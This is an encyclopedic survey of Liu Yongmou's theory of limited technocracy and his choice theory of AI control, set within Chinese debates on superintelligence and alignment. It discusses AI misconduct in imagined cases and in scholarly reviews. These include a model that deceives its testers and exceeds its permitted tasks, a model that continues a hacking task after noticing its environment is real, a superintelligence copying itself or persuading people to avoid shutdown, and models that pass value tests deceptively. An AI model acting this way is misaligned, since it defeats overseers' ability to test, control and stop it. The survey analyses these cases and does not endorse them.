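# Liu Yongmou in Chinese debates on AI ethics, risk and governance

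## Liu Yongmou's theory of limited technocracy, up to 2023

Liu Yongmou (刘永谋, b. 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology and a professor at the School of Philosophy of Renmin University of China, in Beijing. His main subject is technocracy, the running of society by scientific principles, technical methods and expert administration, which he calls 技术治理 ("technical governance") in Chinese. Liu thinks that a modern state needs technical governance but that other values and institutions must limit it, a position he calls limited technocracy. Since 2023 he has also argued that control over artificial intelligence depends on what people choose and what they will sacrifice for it.

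Much of Liu's academic work is history of ideas. His books include a study of the French philosopher Michel Foucault and *行动中的密涅瓦* ("Minerva in Action"), on the role of power in making knowledge. Liu (2012) presented the American economist Thorstein Veblen as the link between earlier and later technocratic thought. Later papers cover Karl Popper's gradual social reform (2017) and the American technocrat Howard Scott (2019). Another paper, *论纽拉特的技治主义思想* ("On Neurath's Thought of Technocracy"), deals with Otto Neurath, the Vienna Circle philosopher who wanted a planned economy with a large role for engineers and social scientists. Liu sets out his own theory in general terms in *技术治理通论* (*General Theory of Technical Governance*), published by Peking University Press in 2023.

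### Instrumentalism and autonomous technology

Philosophers of technology have long argued over two views of technology. Instrumentalism holds that technology is a tool whose use and direction people decide. *Taking a hammer*, a 2024 review in Australian Book Review, calls this still the dominant view and complains that its assumption of neutrality rules out serious study of how technology shapes human affairs. The rival view, autonomous technology, holds that technology develops by its own logic. An introduction from Aberystwyth University links it to technological determinism, the doctrine that technology drives social change. On this view, technology is a force outside society, "changing under its own momentum" and beyond human control.

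In *أخلاقيات التكنولوجيا*, an Arabic translation of his essay on the ethics of technology, Liu (2025) names the American political theorist Langdon Winner as an example of the autonomy view and notes that Chinese readers usually count Marx as an instrumentalist. He says people move from the instrumentalist view to the autonomy view as devices grow more complex. A simple device is plainly a tool, but individuals can no longer understand or steer complex ones, so many conclude that technology is autonomous.

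Liu also describes a middle position, which he credits to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, that technical and social elements shape a design together. He illustrates this with bicycles. The one he remembers from childhood carried people and goods, so it was sturdy and had a basket and a rear seat. Sports bicycles are light and fast, and a shared city bicycle only has to cover the last kilometre to the metro. The mechanics hardly differ, and social purpose accounts for most of the variation.

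Liu objects that the autonomy view easily leads to the belief that people are bound to lose control of technology, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. He holds that instrumentalism and autonomous technology are both philosophical conceptions, which no experiment or observation can confirm or disprove. He seems to rule out evidence too quickly, since whether a society has ever rejected a technology it disliked is a historical question. Still, his position explains why he puts little effort into proving instrumentalism true and concentrates on what people should do.

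### Technical governance

Lan, Zhu and Liu (2021), in *The Rule of Virtue*, trace the American term "technocracy" to the engineer William H. Smyth and the idea behind it to Francis Bacon, Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte. Technocracy became prominent during the Depression, when Scott and others formed a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University in August 1932. Lan, Zhu and Liu find two core ideas in the many versions since: that society should be governed with scientific principles, technical measures and quantitative methods, and that scientists and engineers should replace politicians.

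A government can adopt technocratic methods without giving experts political office. Liu had already made this distinction in *The Benefits of Technocracy in China*, an essay for the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in fall 2016. He points out that every modern society has what he calls sectoral technocracies. Mayors need engineers to design safe water systems, and heads of government would not know about the ozone hole without scientific advisers. Democracies willingly delegate authority to experts in some fields, such as medicine, but contest it bitterly in others, such as climate science.

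China had gone further than most. More than half of the twenty State Council ministries Liu counted had heads with degrees or experience in engineering. He defends this by comparing it with China's past and with the alternatives. Mao's government ignored agricultural expertise in the Great Leap Forward, with disastrous results, and the Cultural Revolution closed many universities. Against that background, Liu calls technocracy "a better and fairer use of power than any other hierarchical system". On democracy, he says only that soft technocracy is more progressive for China than Western proposals that stress democratic institutions and overlook the country's history.

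The essay also contains an early form of the later theory. Liu writes that radical technocrats tried to re-engineer the human condition and produced the tragedies of central planning. Liu sides with moderate technocrats, who practise what Popper called piecemeal social engineering. They introduce a limited reform, check the evidence on how it worked, and use the results to decide what to do next.

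### The 2023 paper on digital governance

Liu developed this into a programme with Tan Taicheng, a lecturer at Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture. Their paper *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向* ("Reconstructing the Cognition and Reorienting the Action of Digital Governance"; Liu and Tan 2023) appeared in the year that the Chinese leadership issued a national plan for a "Digital China". They define digital governance as a form of technical governance in which governments, companies and social organisations use digital technology to work more efficiently, upgrade industry, improve services and promote social development. They see a gap between these tools and the values the tools are supposed to serve. A system can make an office faster but less fair, trusted or accountable, and people who look only at efficiency figures won't notice.

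Their running example is the contact-tracing programme behind China's pandemic health codes. It drew on four kinds of data:

- personal details such as name, sex, identity number and telephone number
- the day's health report, including temperature, symptoms and contact with high-risk people
- the places a person had visited
- test results and vaccination status

People scanned a code at each venue, which sent a record to a server. The programme compared these records with the places infected people had visited and identified anyone who had been there at the same time. The department in charge assigned each contact a level of risk, and the person's code then showed red, yellow or green. People without an acceptable code could not travel freely, and those whom the local authorities had told to stay at home needed official review before they could move about normally again.

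Liu and Tan think this worked better than the older method, in which many staff reconstructed infection chains by hand. They cite a survey in which more than nine in ten respondents wanted such technology to do more in health, city management, transport and tourism. The survey dates from 2020, so it does not measure opinion after two more years of codes.

The first proposal is to restrain "computational rationality" in officials' thinking. This is the habit of treating a social problem as one of measurement and calculation, and then treating the result as neutral. Liu and Tan trace it from Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as a machine, through the French engineers who standardised weights and measures, to modern statistics and algorithms. It rests on the unstated premise that more data always yields more knowledge. They reply that an algorithm is a simplified model with uncertain outputs,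 and that sound mathematics and a working program are not enough to produce a policy that fits society.

They support the point with a British case from Engelmann and colleagues' research on pandemic modelling. At first the British government treated epidemic models as speculation, and the public trusted neither the policymakers nor the forecasters. When the models missed the timing of the peak, officials used the error to defend their inaction. Then public anxiety rose, experts revised the models and the government announced emergency lockdowns. The models counted as a reason for intervention only once public expectations and the forecasts had converged, so their authority depended on politics as well as accuracy.

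Liu and Tan propose combining technical solutions with deliberative procedures, and estimating risks and benefits before any large-scale rollout. This is the least developed part of the paper, since they do not say who deliberates or what happens if the deliberators refuse. They also write that wider or better data mining makes an algorithm's predictions more precise, which comes close to the premise they have just criticised.

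**Balancing governance against resistance.** The health code, presented earlier as a success, serves here as a warning. Some local departments used the codes in breach of the rules, and the public objected. Liu and Tan distinguish excessive governance, which takes real technical methods too far, from pseudo-technical governance, whose practitioners invoke science while pursuing power or private interest. Officials also devised a "civility code" and a "teacher ethics code", which applied the format to conduct instead of infection. Liu and Tan would accept even the civility code as an innovation so long as it only improved public services, but they warn that past a certain limit it enlarges official power.

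People resisted, some by making apps that generated fake codes. Liu and Tan call such behaviour "anti-governance" (反治理). They note that the forgeries broke the rules on information security and disease control, but they don't treat resistance simply as disorder, because it can be a sign that governance has gone further than people will tolerate. Officials can also go slow, by leaving data collection to the machines and blaming the equipment or a software upgrade when something fails. They can also gather so much useless information that the office runs worse than before, which Liu and Tan call "digital bureaucratism". Liu and Tan advise understanding and tolerating resistance as well as controlling it, and settling in advance which duties fall to the state, to companies, and to those who hold or process the data.

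Liu and Tan's third proposal is to take limited technocracy as the guide, and they quote its definition from *General Theory of Technical Governance*. By this definition, technology raises efficiency in certain fields, on certain problems and on certain occasions, and administrators should use technical methods there first and as far as possible. On this view, they should also remember that science has limits, and therefore technical governance does too, and that technology is valuable as an instrument of efficiency, not as truth. The definition thus favours technical methods by default, subject to these limits.

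Three directions for policy follow. Digital experts, governance specialists and working administrators should consult one another, because each group knows things the others don't. Institutions should restrain the power of both administrators and experts, since experts have their own interests and know little outside their field. Officials should separate governance from manipulation, which begins where technical control infringes the public's basic rights.

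That last line is hard to draw with the criteria Liu and Tan give. They say that technical governance normally deals with populations in the statistical sense, not with the exact behaviour of single persons. The health code, the paper's central example, assigned a status to each person by name, so it would fail this test if the test were read strictly. A loose reading would permit nearly anything short of dictatorship. In their conclusion, Liu and Tan also count moderate control and the reshaping of individual behaviour as normal digital governance, provided that it does not go too far or serve totalitarian ends.

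Liu and Tan describe limited technocracy as a critical integration of instrumentalism and determinism, not a compromise between them. They accept the determinist observation that digital tools are never neutral and can harden into rules of life, but they are instrumentalists about the direction of technology. They reject the calls to halt ChatGPT's expansion because, they argue, these rest on a false determinist premise and put off the more important question of where to steer the technology.

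### Liu Dachun on responsibility

Another Renmin philosopher, Liu Dachun (刘大椿), had criticized the same two views years earlier in *现代科技的伦理反思* ("Ethical Reflection on Modern Technology"), an essay that Tencent's technology site carried in May 2006. He and Liu Yongmou are co-authors, with Wang Bolu and Ding Junqiang, of *Reconsideration of Science and Technology I*, a 2023 book that Mitcham and Nordmann reviewed. Liu Dachun writes in the essay that science and technology are something living people are doing, not a finished product outside them, so calling technology either a tool or an enslaver is an evasion. He argues that people who see it only as a tool pursue their military or commercial aim and think about ethics only once the damage is plain, as in the policy of polluting first and cleaning up later, while people who see it as a master have nobody to hold responsible.

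Instead he proposes an ethical "soft landing" for new technologies. Supporters, opponents and people who are cautious would publicly explain their positions and premises until they reach some agreement on the conditions for accepting a technology. Meanwhile, scientists and decision-makers would disclose the risks and restrain their own research. His examples are bioethics review boards and the pauses researchers in some new fields had proposed for their own work.

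Liu Dachun and Liu Yongmou both reject fatalism and deny that technology is neutral, but they disagree about halting its development. Liu Dachun puts the public interest above every other principle of research ethics and accepts that it can justify a temporary or permanent ban on a line of research. Liu Yongmou and Tan treat a halt as a way of avoiding the question of direction. Liu Dachun's later idea of "reconsideration" (审度) means weighing up science and technology and then making a choice. *底线思维与科技审度* (Liu Yidong, 2024) applies this idea to the risks of what he calls the current AI explosion.

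### Whether technocrats will limit themselves

Limited technocracy requires those who hold technical power to accept restraint, and critics doubt that they will. Political scientists in China have raised this doubt about the administration itself. Peng (2020), in *技术治理的限度及其转型*, argues that technical governance improves what a bureaucracy already does well, which is mainly solving small-scale problems that it can diagnose and treat. It cannot fix the bureaucracy's built-in defects, and Peng wants officials to stop treating technical methods as justified in themselves. Zhang and Li, in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革*, warn that algorithmic government also takes political questions out of politics, and they call for a return to political control.

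Liu acknowledges the problem in the 2016 essay, where he writes that engineers and economists in office can use the authority of their expertise to protect their own political interests. He also rejects the political theorist Daniel A. Bell's flattering account of Chinese meritocracy, because loyalty to the party and personal ties to its leaders still count heavily in promotion. He replies that government without expertise is worse. This may well be true, but it gives no reason to expect experts in office to show restraint.

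The 2021 paper with Lan and Qin Zhu takes another approach, based on the Confucian "rule of virtue". It argues that leaders should be selected for their superior moral and intellectual qualities, and that the systems they build should contribute to the moral progress of society. Lan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want technocracy to replace democracy. But their proposal depends on a selection process that finds virtuous people, and Liu had explained five years earlier why the existing process often rewards something other than virtue.

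By 2023 the emphasis has moved to institutions. Liu and Tan call for legal protection of personal data, institutional checks on experts, and public participation in the design and running of smart cities. This is a better answer because it does not depend on good character, but enforcement is a problem. Liu and Tan observe that algorithmic government moves power from legislatures to the administration, and from there to technocrats, yet they name no court, assembly or other body outside the administration that could take it back. In the health-code case, the pressure for restraint came from public criticism and from people who forged their codes.

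## Liu's argument that controlling AI is a matter of choice, from 2023

Limits on technical governance work only if someone is willing to impose them and accept their drawbacks. Liu takes up this condition in his essay on the ethics of technology, which proposes what he calls the choice theory of technological control. The essay addresses fellow philosophers of technology and reads like a talk. Nawaf al-Ahmari's October 2025 Arabic translation names a text on the Chinese site Aisixiang (爱思想) as its source but gives no date for it. The essay's references to generative AI suggest that Liu wrote it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

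### The new veil of ignorance

Liu divides the history of machines into four stages: hand tools, mechanical machines, automatic machines and intelligent machines. Intelligent machines are still early in their development, but he thinks they are already weakening the boundary between person and machine, both at the physical interface and in mental life. Nobody can yet observe how people and machines will relate when the technology matures, but people have to make decisions now that will shape that relation.

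He calls this predicament the new veil of ignorance, after a device John Rawls made famous in political philosophy. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. Someone who might turn out to be among the weakest has a reason to support a system that protects the weak. In Liu's version, people don't know what form and abilities AI will have, how it will live with them, which way it will change society, or what tendencies to good and evil will come with it. Liu compares them to a blind man feeling an elephant. He also draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde's "alterity relation", in which a person deals with a technology as if with another being. Liu thinks AI is coming close to being an "other" wholly separate from humans.

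The comparison with Rawls is looser than the name suggests. Rawls's imagined parties know the general facts about human society but not the facts about themselves, so they cannot design rules that favour themselves. Liu's decision-makers, such as a chip company, a ministry or a translator whose job is at risk, know who they are but lack knowledge of the world they are deciding about. The new veil describes deciding under deep uncertainty, but it does not make the parties impartial or offer a procedure for reaching a fair agreement.

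Rawls also argued that people should guard against the worst case first when they cannot estimate probabilities, the worst case is intolerable, and they care little about gains beyond a secure minimum. Liu does not draw this conclusion, although he counts human extinction among the possible outcomes. Following the rule strictly would mean more caution about AI than he recommends. He could reply that the gains from AI matter too much to give up for security, but he doesn't make that argument in the essay.

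### Affinity, hostility and cooperation

Liu sorts current opinion into three views of how people and machines relate: affinity, in which machines help people; hostility, in which machines threaten them; and cooperation, in which the two develop together. He connects affinity and hostility with the old debate between instrumentalism and autonomous technology. Cooperation faces the problem of the new veil of ignorance, because people would have to plan a shared future with machines whose nature they don't know.

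Liu rejects the idea of autonomous technology mainly because it encourages fatalism. He finds co-evolution, the theory behind the picture of cooperation, very reasonable, and accepts that humans and machines will go on evolving together. But he objects that the theory takes a general scientific and philosophical view, far from people's immediate situation. Two species can evolve together until one dies out, and nothing in a theory of their co-evolution would mark that outcome as worse than any other. Liu wants people to look at the process from the human side and choose strategies that secure their own welfare as it continues.

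He then considers the suggestion that people should accept extinction if co-evolution leads to it. Liu finds this laughable. He asks when science or technology was ever meant to destroy people instead of serving them, and who would preserve human civilisations and continue building their values once humans had gone. He suspects that anyone who recommends acceptance really believes in autonomous technology.

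The remark about purpose fails, since a technology can kill people without anyone having designed it to. A person who regards intelligent machines as humanity's heirs would also answer the question about civilisation by saying that the machines would look after it. Liu's suspicion is better founded, because recommending acceptance in advance means assuming that the outcome is already fixed, and nobody behind the new veil of ignorance has grounds for that much confidence.

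### Will and sacrifice

Liu argues that experiments cannot settle the dispute between instrumentalism and autonomous technology. He says both sides want to know whether people can control technology, and that the answer depends on human choices. He asks whether people have the will and courage to control how technology develops and, more importantly in his view, what they are ready to sacrifice for that control.

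Liu's example is smartphone addiction. The phone is so entertaining, he says, that some people wonder why they need a partner. Everyone knows how to switch a phone off, but to control the addiction, people have to limit the sensory stimulation they get from it and so give up some of the pleasure. Someone who complains that phones have taken over may mean only that they are unwilling to do this. By the same reasoning, people who say their city cannot reduce its traffic may simply be unwilling to accept slower journeys.

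Liu's argument is incomplete because, if no evidence can decide between instrumentalism and the theory of autonomous technology, the second may still be true, and then willpower would achieve nothing. He needs a further, practical premise, and he comes close to giving one when he complains about fatalism. People who think control is impossible won't attempt it, so they lose it even where they could have had it, while people who try and fail are hardly worse off. This is a decent reason to act like an instrumentalist without knowing that instrumentalism is true. But it weakens as the sacrifices grow, because a futile attempt then leaves people much worse off.

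The Amish, a Christian community in North America, are probably the best evidence that a society can do what Liu asks. In *Mastering Technology*, Pan Yaping and Yan Huoqi describe how the Amish refuse radio, television and the internet and restrict telephones, cars, electricity, tractors and computers. Pan and Yan attribute this to the doctrine of separation from the world and to the spirit of *Gelassenheit*, roughly yielding or composure. The Amish may accept technologies compatible with these values, and they reject or limit others. Pan and Yan conclude that values can contend with technology and even control it.

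That supports Liu on the importance of sacrifice, but the Amish have two advantages that AI policymakers lack. They already agree on the values they make sacrifices for, whereas Liu doesn't say how a country of 1.4 billion people, let alone humanity, would reach such agreement. They can also see how television or cars affect their neighbours before they decide, so they are not choosing behind Liu's veil.

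The smartphone example also leaves out the problem of coordination. A user who gives up an evening's entertainment gets the benefit personally, but a company or country that holds back on AI bears most of the loss, shares any gain in safety with everyone else, and may see a rival build the same system a few months later. Liu writes of "humans" choosing as if they were a single agent. Suppose every developer would slow down if the others did, but none can verify what the others are doing. They all have the will and are ready for the sacrifice, but they still fail to control the technology because they have no institution through which to act together.

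Liu comes closest to saying who should choose when he ends the essay by calling his theory Marxist in essence, with technology as a tool for building socialism with Chinese characteristics. This is close to the official doctrine expressed in the title of a July 2026 commentary in the party journal *Qiushi*, "Let technology forever be people's tool". It also brings back instrumentalism, this time as a political commitment rather than a theory he has evidence for. He admits that the practical recommendations may need further development.

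### Robots and the people behind them

Liu thinks people could still choose to keep control in a society full of robots, even though he expects that nobody in such a society could draw a firm line between human and machine. He remarks that philosophers have failed for thousands of years to define the human being, and that even Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, couldn't quite do it. He suggests that a human being is uncertainty embodied. Separating people from machines therefore expresses the value that nobody should treat a person as a machine. He adds that as robots advance, people should not treat robots as machines either.

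Liu goes on to say that rights, whether of humans or of robots, express relations between people that machines mediate. On that account, a rule against battering a companion robot would concern its owner and the other people around it rather than the robot. Li (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, similarly argues that robots cannot bear responsibility because they lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. In Li's view, people bear all of it, so "robot ethics" can only mean the ethics of those who design, develop, apply and operate robots. Xia Yonghong gives AI more standing in a proposal called value symbiosis, which holds that people and AI should benefit and recognise each other.

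Liu concludes that people should stay in control. This could conflict with the principle that robots should not be treated as machines if the reason for that principle is something about the robots, such as an ability to suffer, because their interests could then sometimes count against human control. There is no conflict if the only reason is the effect on people, but the principle then implies very little about robots. Liu's account of rights seems to commit him to this second, weaker reading.

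### Ethics without prohibition

Liu opens the essay worried about what his own field, the philosophy of technology, can still contribute. Economists, lawyers, sociologists and scholars of media and management have taken up questions that used to belong to it, and they have far more resources and influence. He distinguishes three ways of studying the ethics of algorithms. Normative work applies ethical standards to control how AI develops, structural work examines how a subject is built and what functions it has, and critical work reflects philosophically on what exists and usually finds fault with it. He thinks Chinese researchers should combine all three.

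Liu opposes what he calls total critique in the manner of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He equates it with rejecting technology altogether, which he says is both unacceptable and incorrect. The equation is unfair to Heidegger, who in a 1955 address recommended letting technical devices into daily life without giving them any power over what matters most. Heidegger called this attitude *Gelassenheit*, the word the Amish use, and it is similar to what Liu wants from smartphone users.

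Liu also objects to colleagues who think the ethics of technology means controlling technology and setting prohibitions. He would rather ask how to guide its development so that it becomes more ethical and more acceptable to society. In support, he cites Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who says the task is less to put technology into ethics than to put ethics into technology. Liu concludes that philosophers should understand the technology in depth, since moral comment without that knowledge will have no effect. They should also leave aside old topics such as subjectivity and make recommendations that people can carry out, preferably after "fieldwork" with engineers, policymakers and the public.

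A theory of technological control seems odd alongside a complaint about ethics as control, but the two are consistent if control means steering through design and policy, and the complaint is only about outsiders who issue prohibitions. Steering and prohibition overlap, though. When engineers train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, they build ethics into the technology, as Duan recommends, but they also prevent it from performing a function. The question about sacrifice also implies restriction, because making a sacrifice means giving something up.

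Other Chinese philosophers leave more room for prohibition than Liu does. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development from the Perspective of Science Culture*, start from the principle that not everything science makes possible ought to be done. They want AI development to leave people with useful roles of their own, protect natural human instincts, avoid injustice from a technological divide, and prevent simplified ways of passing on culture from weakening it. To balance what is possible against what is permissible, they propose assessing a technology before making a decision, adjusting its governance as it develops, and reconsidering periodically. Liu could accept nearly all of these procedures, but he and they disagree over whether an assessment may lead to prohibition.

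### Whether to leave some AI unbuilt

In the essay, Liu does not name any kind of AI that people should decline to build. He says that generative AI is certain to go on developing, given China's present situation and the world's growing technological competition. This certainty is strange given his own theory, under which development continues because governments and companies are unwilling to accept the consequences of falling behind, not because of the technology itself. He argues that control is a matter of choice but treats the largest choice, whether to keep developing generative AI, as already made.

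His 2024 article *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of Artificial General Intelligence") suggests another reason for his reluctance. Liu argues that engineers have no consistent definition or measure of artificial general intelligence, so technical discussion of it falls into a "nominalist dilemma", an argument over a name. Promoters exaggerate what it will do, which helps the industry but also causes problems, while writers in the humanities use predictions about it to criticise technical and social risks. He asks policymakers to weigh these claims carefully and find a "dialectical" path suited to China's conditions. A government could hardly ban something without an agreed definition, though it could set limits based on measurable abilities or computing power.

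Seredkina and Liu (2024) are similarly cautious because of uncertainty about present systems in *Chat GPT and the Voices of Reason, Responsibility, and Regulation*, their editorial to a special issue on ChatGPT. They contrast the chatbot with Socratic dialogue, in which people pursue truth by active thinking. ChatGPT, they write, produces plausible answers from its training data without personal experience, intuition or empathy. They then ask whether this is really so, and whether people are underestimating how far language models could still grow.

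Liu's work implies that a limited and controlled path for AI would consist of limits on its use and direction. This is consistent with limited technocracy and with the piecemeal method he takes from Popper. But piecemeal correction works only if people survive their mistakes and can undo them, as when a city withdraws a health code. If a system might escape human control for good, the limit has to come before anyone builds or runs it, and Liu himself raises that possibility by mentioning extinction.

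### Two imagined cases

Two imagined cases, neither of them Liu's own, allow a rough test of the choice theory.

Suppose a developer facing intense competition finishes a new model and tests whether it acts as humans intend. The model deceives its testers and goes beyond the tasks it is permitted to do, so the developer shelves it. That decision would be hard to reconcile with the view that technology advances regardless of what its makers want.

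The sacrifice might be modest, however. If the developer can release a corrected successor a few weeks later, it gives up much less than it would by abandoning a line of development. The decision also depends on tests good enough to reveal the fault, since the same managers, however resolute, would release the model if the tests missed it.

The other case is harder for Liu. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in what everyone involved believes is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet. The model encounters evidence that its surroundings are real, continues its task anyway, and breaks into an outside company's network.

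This developer meant to keep the test inside a simulation, so a lack of will in the ordinary sense does not explain the break-in. Liu could answer that the developer also chose how much time and money to spend on checking the setup, and that a greater sacrifice would have kept the model off the internet. That is a fair reply about the faulty connection, but it is less persuasive about the model's recklessness, since even a developer who cared about nothing else would need a reliable method of training it out. Without such a method, the developer could be sure of preventing the behaviour only by not running or not building the model.

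## Where Liu stands in the Chinese debate on superintelligence and alignment, 2025 to 2026

The argument for leaving a system unbuilt is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Technological Ethics* (Liu, 2025), the essay that sets out the choice theory, covers AI in general and does not treat superintelligence separately. Other Chinese writers who took up the subject in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether such a system would still be a tool, whether people could control it, and whether anyone should slow the work down or give some of it up. Most of them do not refer to Liu. Xia Yonghong cites him once, but otherwise where Liu agrees or disagrees with these writers is a matter of interpretation.

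### The tool view

The *Qiushi* commentary of July 2026, published under the pen name Wen Ping (文平), gives official backing to the view that AI is a tool. Wen objects to people who treat algorithms, data and computing power as the standard for decisions and want algorithms to dominate business, social life and the design of institutions. Against them, Wen cites Marx's view that machines embody human powers, extend people's abilities and free their labour. On this view, AI remains a product of human work and intellect, however large the model.

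Wen accepts that a tool can do harm. People may come to see their own growth as a set of parameters and other people as user profiles. The danger increases when AI distributes information, resources and opportunities by rules that the public can neither understand nor question. Wen therefore wants laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation. Wen also wants ethics review from research to use, legal responsibility for companies, and public education. In support, Wen quotes a speech of 8 July 2026 in which Xi Jinping said that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident and asked for development and security to go together.

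Liu agrees with most of Wen's argument. Like Wen, he calls his view Marxist, and the worship of algorithms that Wen attacks is close to what Liu and Tan call computational rationality. But Wen moves between two claims, that AI is a tool by nature and that people should keep it one. If the first were true without qualification, people would have less need to worry about keeping AI a tool. Liu avoids this difficulty by defending only the second claim.

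Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, defend the first claim in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* (2026). They think people who fear rule by conscious machines have "deified" AI because they don't understand how it works. In their account, AI simulates some functions of the brain's left hemisphere, which they match with the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. They attribute creative thinking from experience, imagination and inspiration to the right hemisphere and the limbic system, and hold that AI cannot replace it even in principle.

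This argument is weak because neural networks recognise patterns without following explicit rules, and so resemble Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 at least as much as his slow System 2. A machine could also escape control without thinking as people do.

Wang and Zhang's argument about what people ought to do is better, and it doesn't depend on the brain. They take the story of Cook Ding from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, in which a butcher carves oxen with such skill that the work is good for his health. Suppose someone invents a "smart knife" that sees every joint and cuts more cleanly than he can. The knife would be expensive to make and repair. Using it efficiently would mean bringing oxen from many places to one slaughterhouse and then sending the meat out again. The cook would lose work that benefited his body and mind. Wang and Zhang conclude that better carving alone does not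 justify the knife. They argue that the Dao, which here means the best way of fitting a technique to society, nature, morality and health, should guide the technique.

Wang and Zhang ask what people give up when they adopt a technology, whereas Liu asks what they must give up to control it. A sensible decision has to consider both. Liu's smartphone user, for example, loses some pleasure by putting the phone away, but may have already lost more by using it.

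### Systems that stop being tools

In *Superintelligence development*, an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng Yi (2026) does not extend the tool view to superintelligence. Zeng, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes artificial general intelligence as an information-processing tool at about the human level. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with consciousness and many thoughts that people could not follow. He warns that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn the difference into a catastrophe. The danger he describes would not require the system to be conscious or to have thoughts beyond human understanding.

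Zeng expects reinforcement learning from human feedback, the present method of teaching values, to fail at that level. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. He does not explain in detail why it would fail, but people can hardly judge answers they cannot understand. He hopes that a superintelligence would instead develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is more a hope than a method, because a system free to form its own morality might form a bad one, and Zeng himself raises the possibility of a "super-malevolent" machine.

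Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, gives a longer argument against treating superintelligence as an improved tool. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), criticises the idea that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are points on one line. He finds three breaks in it:

- a technical break, when a tool becomes an agent that acts in the world
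- a philosophical break, when a machine becomes a knower and gains knowledge from experience that no human body has had
- an ontological break, when the arrival of a new kind of being changes how people themselves exist

Liu's example of the technical break is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots and can identify an object to use as an improvised hammer. He takes such abilities as signs of a degree of subjecthood. RT-2 shows that a machine can choose means its makers did not specify, but this falls well short of showing that it is a subject.

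Yang's remarks on shutdown are more convincing. Nobody owes a broken appliance an explanation before throwing it away, but a superintelligence that learned of a plan to switch it off might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or try to talk people out of it. Whether or not it was conscious, its owner could no longer rely on being able to stop using it at will, as with an ordinary tool.

Liu and Yang both think AI can become an "other", so Liu is closer to Yang than the label "instrumentalist" suggests. But Yang thinks it is hasty to apply Ihde's category, which Liu uses, to superintelligence, because a superintelligence's experience and intentions would differ too much from a human's. Yang and colleagues also call the tool view short-termist in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a 2026 Fudan report that lists Liu among its expert advisers.

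Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews four scientific proposals for dealing with superintelligence. The first is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which many regard as too idealistic. The second, superalignment, extends value alignment to superintelligence, but it requires the weaker party to prevail over the stronger. The third would delay superintelligence by feeding models synthetic data until their performance collapses. Yang calls this controversial. The fourth would use distillation to weaken the system. Yang also mentions the "Gödel bomb", a philosophical thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned.

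Yang proposes that a superintelligence should take "humans as ends" as its highest principle. If ordered to shut down, it would switch itself off without copying itself or trying to change people's minds. The proposal describes the desired behaviour but gives no method of producing it. A developer who could reliably instil that principle would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Yang would have the machine make the sacrifice that Liu asks of people, but people must decide whether to build the machine before they know whether it will obey.

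### Doubts about value alignment

Liu has doubts about value alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values and intentions. In January 2024 he published a newspaper article whose title calls it a dangerous attempt. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, cites the article to argue that human values change over time, so engineers have no fixed set of values to align AI with. Xia adds that people of the same time and place hold conflicting moral views, and that forcing machines to follow one set of values may strengthen whichever group is already dominant.

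Xia also has a technical objection. In the best-known stories about alignment, a machine causes a disaster by following an order literally. For example, a system told to make paperclips turns all available resources into paperclips. Xia thinks such a machine is too stupid, because it misses what any normal speaker would take for granted. He illustrates the difficulty with three robots imagined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, each sent to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb. The first pulls out the cart that holds both the battery and the bomb. The second works through the consequences of moving the cart, including irrelevant ones such as the colour of the room, until the bomb explodes. The third is still sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

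Xia argues that people avoid this trap because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them and others don't. A machine that shared their common sense would need a vulnerable body and interests of its own, but it would then form its own values, which might be hostile to people. Xia submitted the paper in March 2024, and its premise most vulnerable to later progress is that language models cannot pick up enough common sense from text. The conclusion could still hold if machines developed independent goals in some other way.

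His answer is value symbiosis, which has two principles. The first is mutual benefit, in which people and machines would occupy different niches and need each other's skills. Machines might, for example, prefer deserts to sunny fields and depend on electricity that people generate. The second is mutual recognition, in which each side would accept that the other has value in itself, since wars over religion and ideology show that shared material interests do not guarantee peace.

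Xia would also stop a superintelligence from controlling all production or developing more general abilities than people have. A system within those limits would hardly be superintelligent, and people would have to impose them before it could refuse. His symbiosis therefore begins with the kind of human decision that interests Liu. Xia concludes that people can either stop innovation to avoid its risks or continue and deal with new risks as they arise, but that either way they must have the courage to accept the consequences.

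Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, build on Xia's proposal and turn the worry about alignment around. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, of Southeast University in Nanjing, define "reverse value alignment" as people adapting their values to AI. It has three stages:

- **Value deception.** A model appears to have human values, perhaps because it has learned to pass the tests or because a company has advertised it that way, and people stop being careful.
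- **Transfer of sovereignty.** Users learn to phrase their questions and even their thoughts in the form a machine handles best, and they rely on it for moral guidance.
- **Reverse colonisation.** People give priority to whatever a computer can calculate and push other values to the margin, without the AI having set out to cause this.

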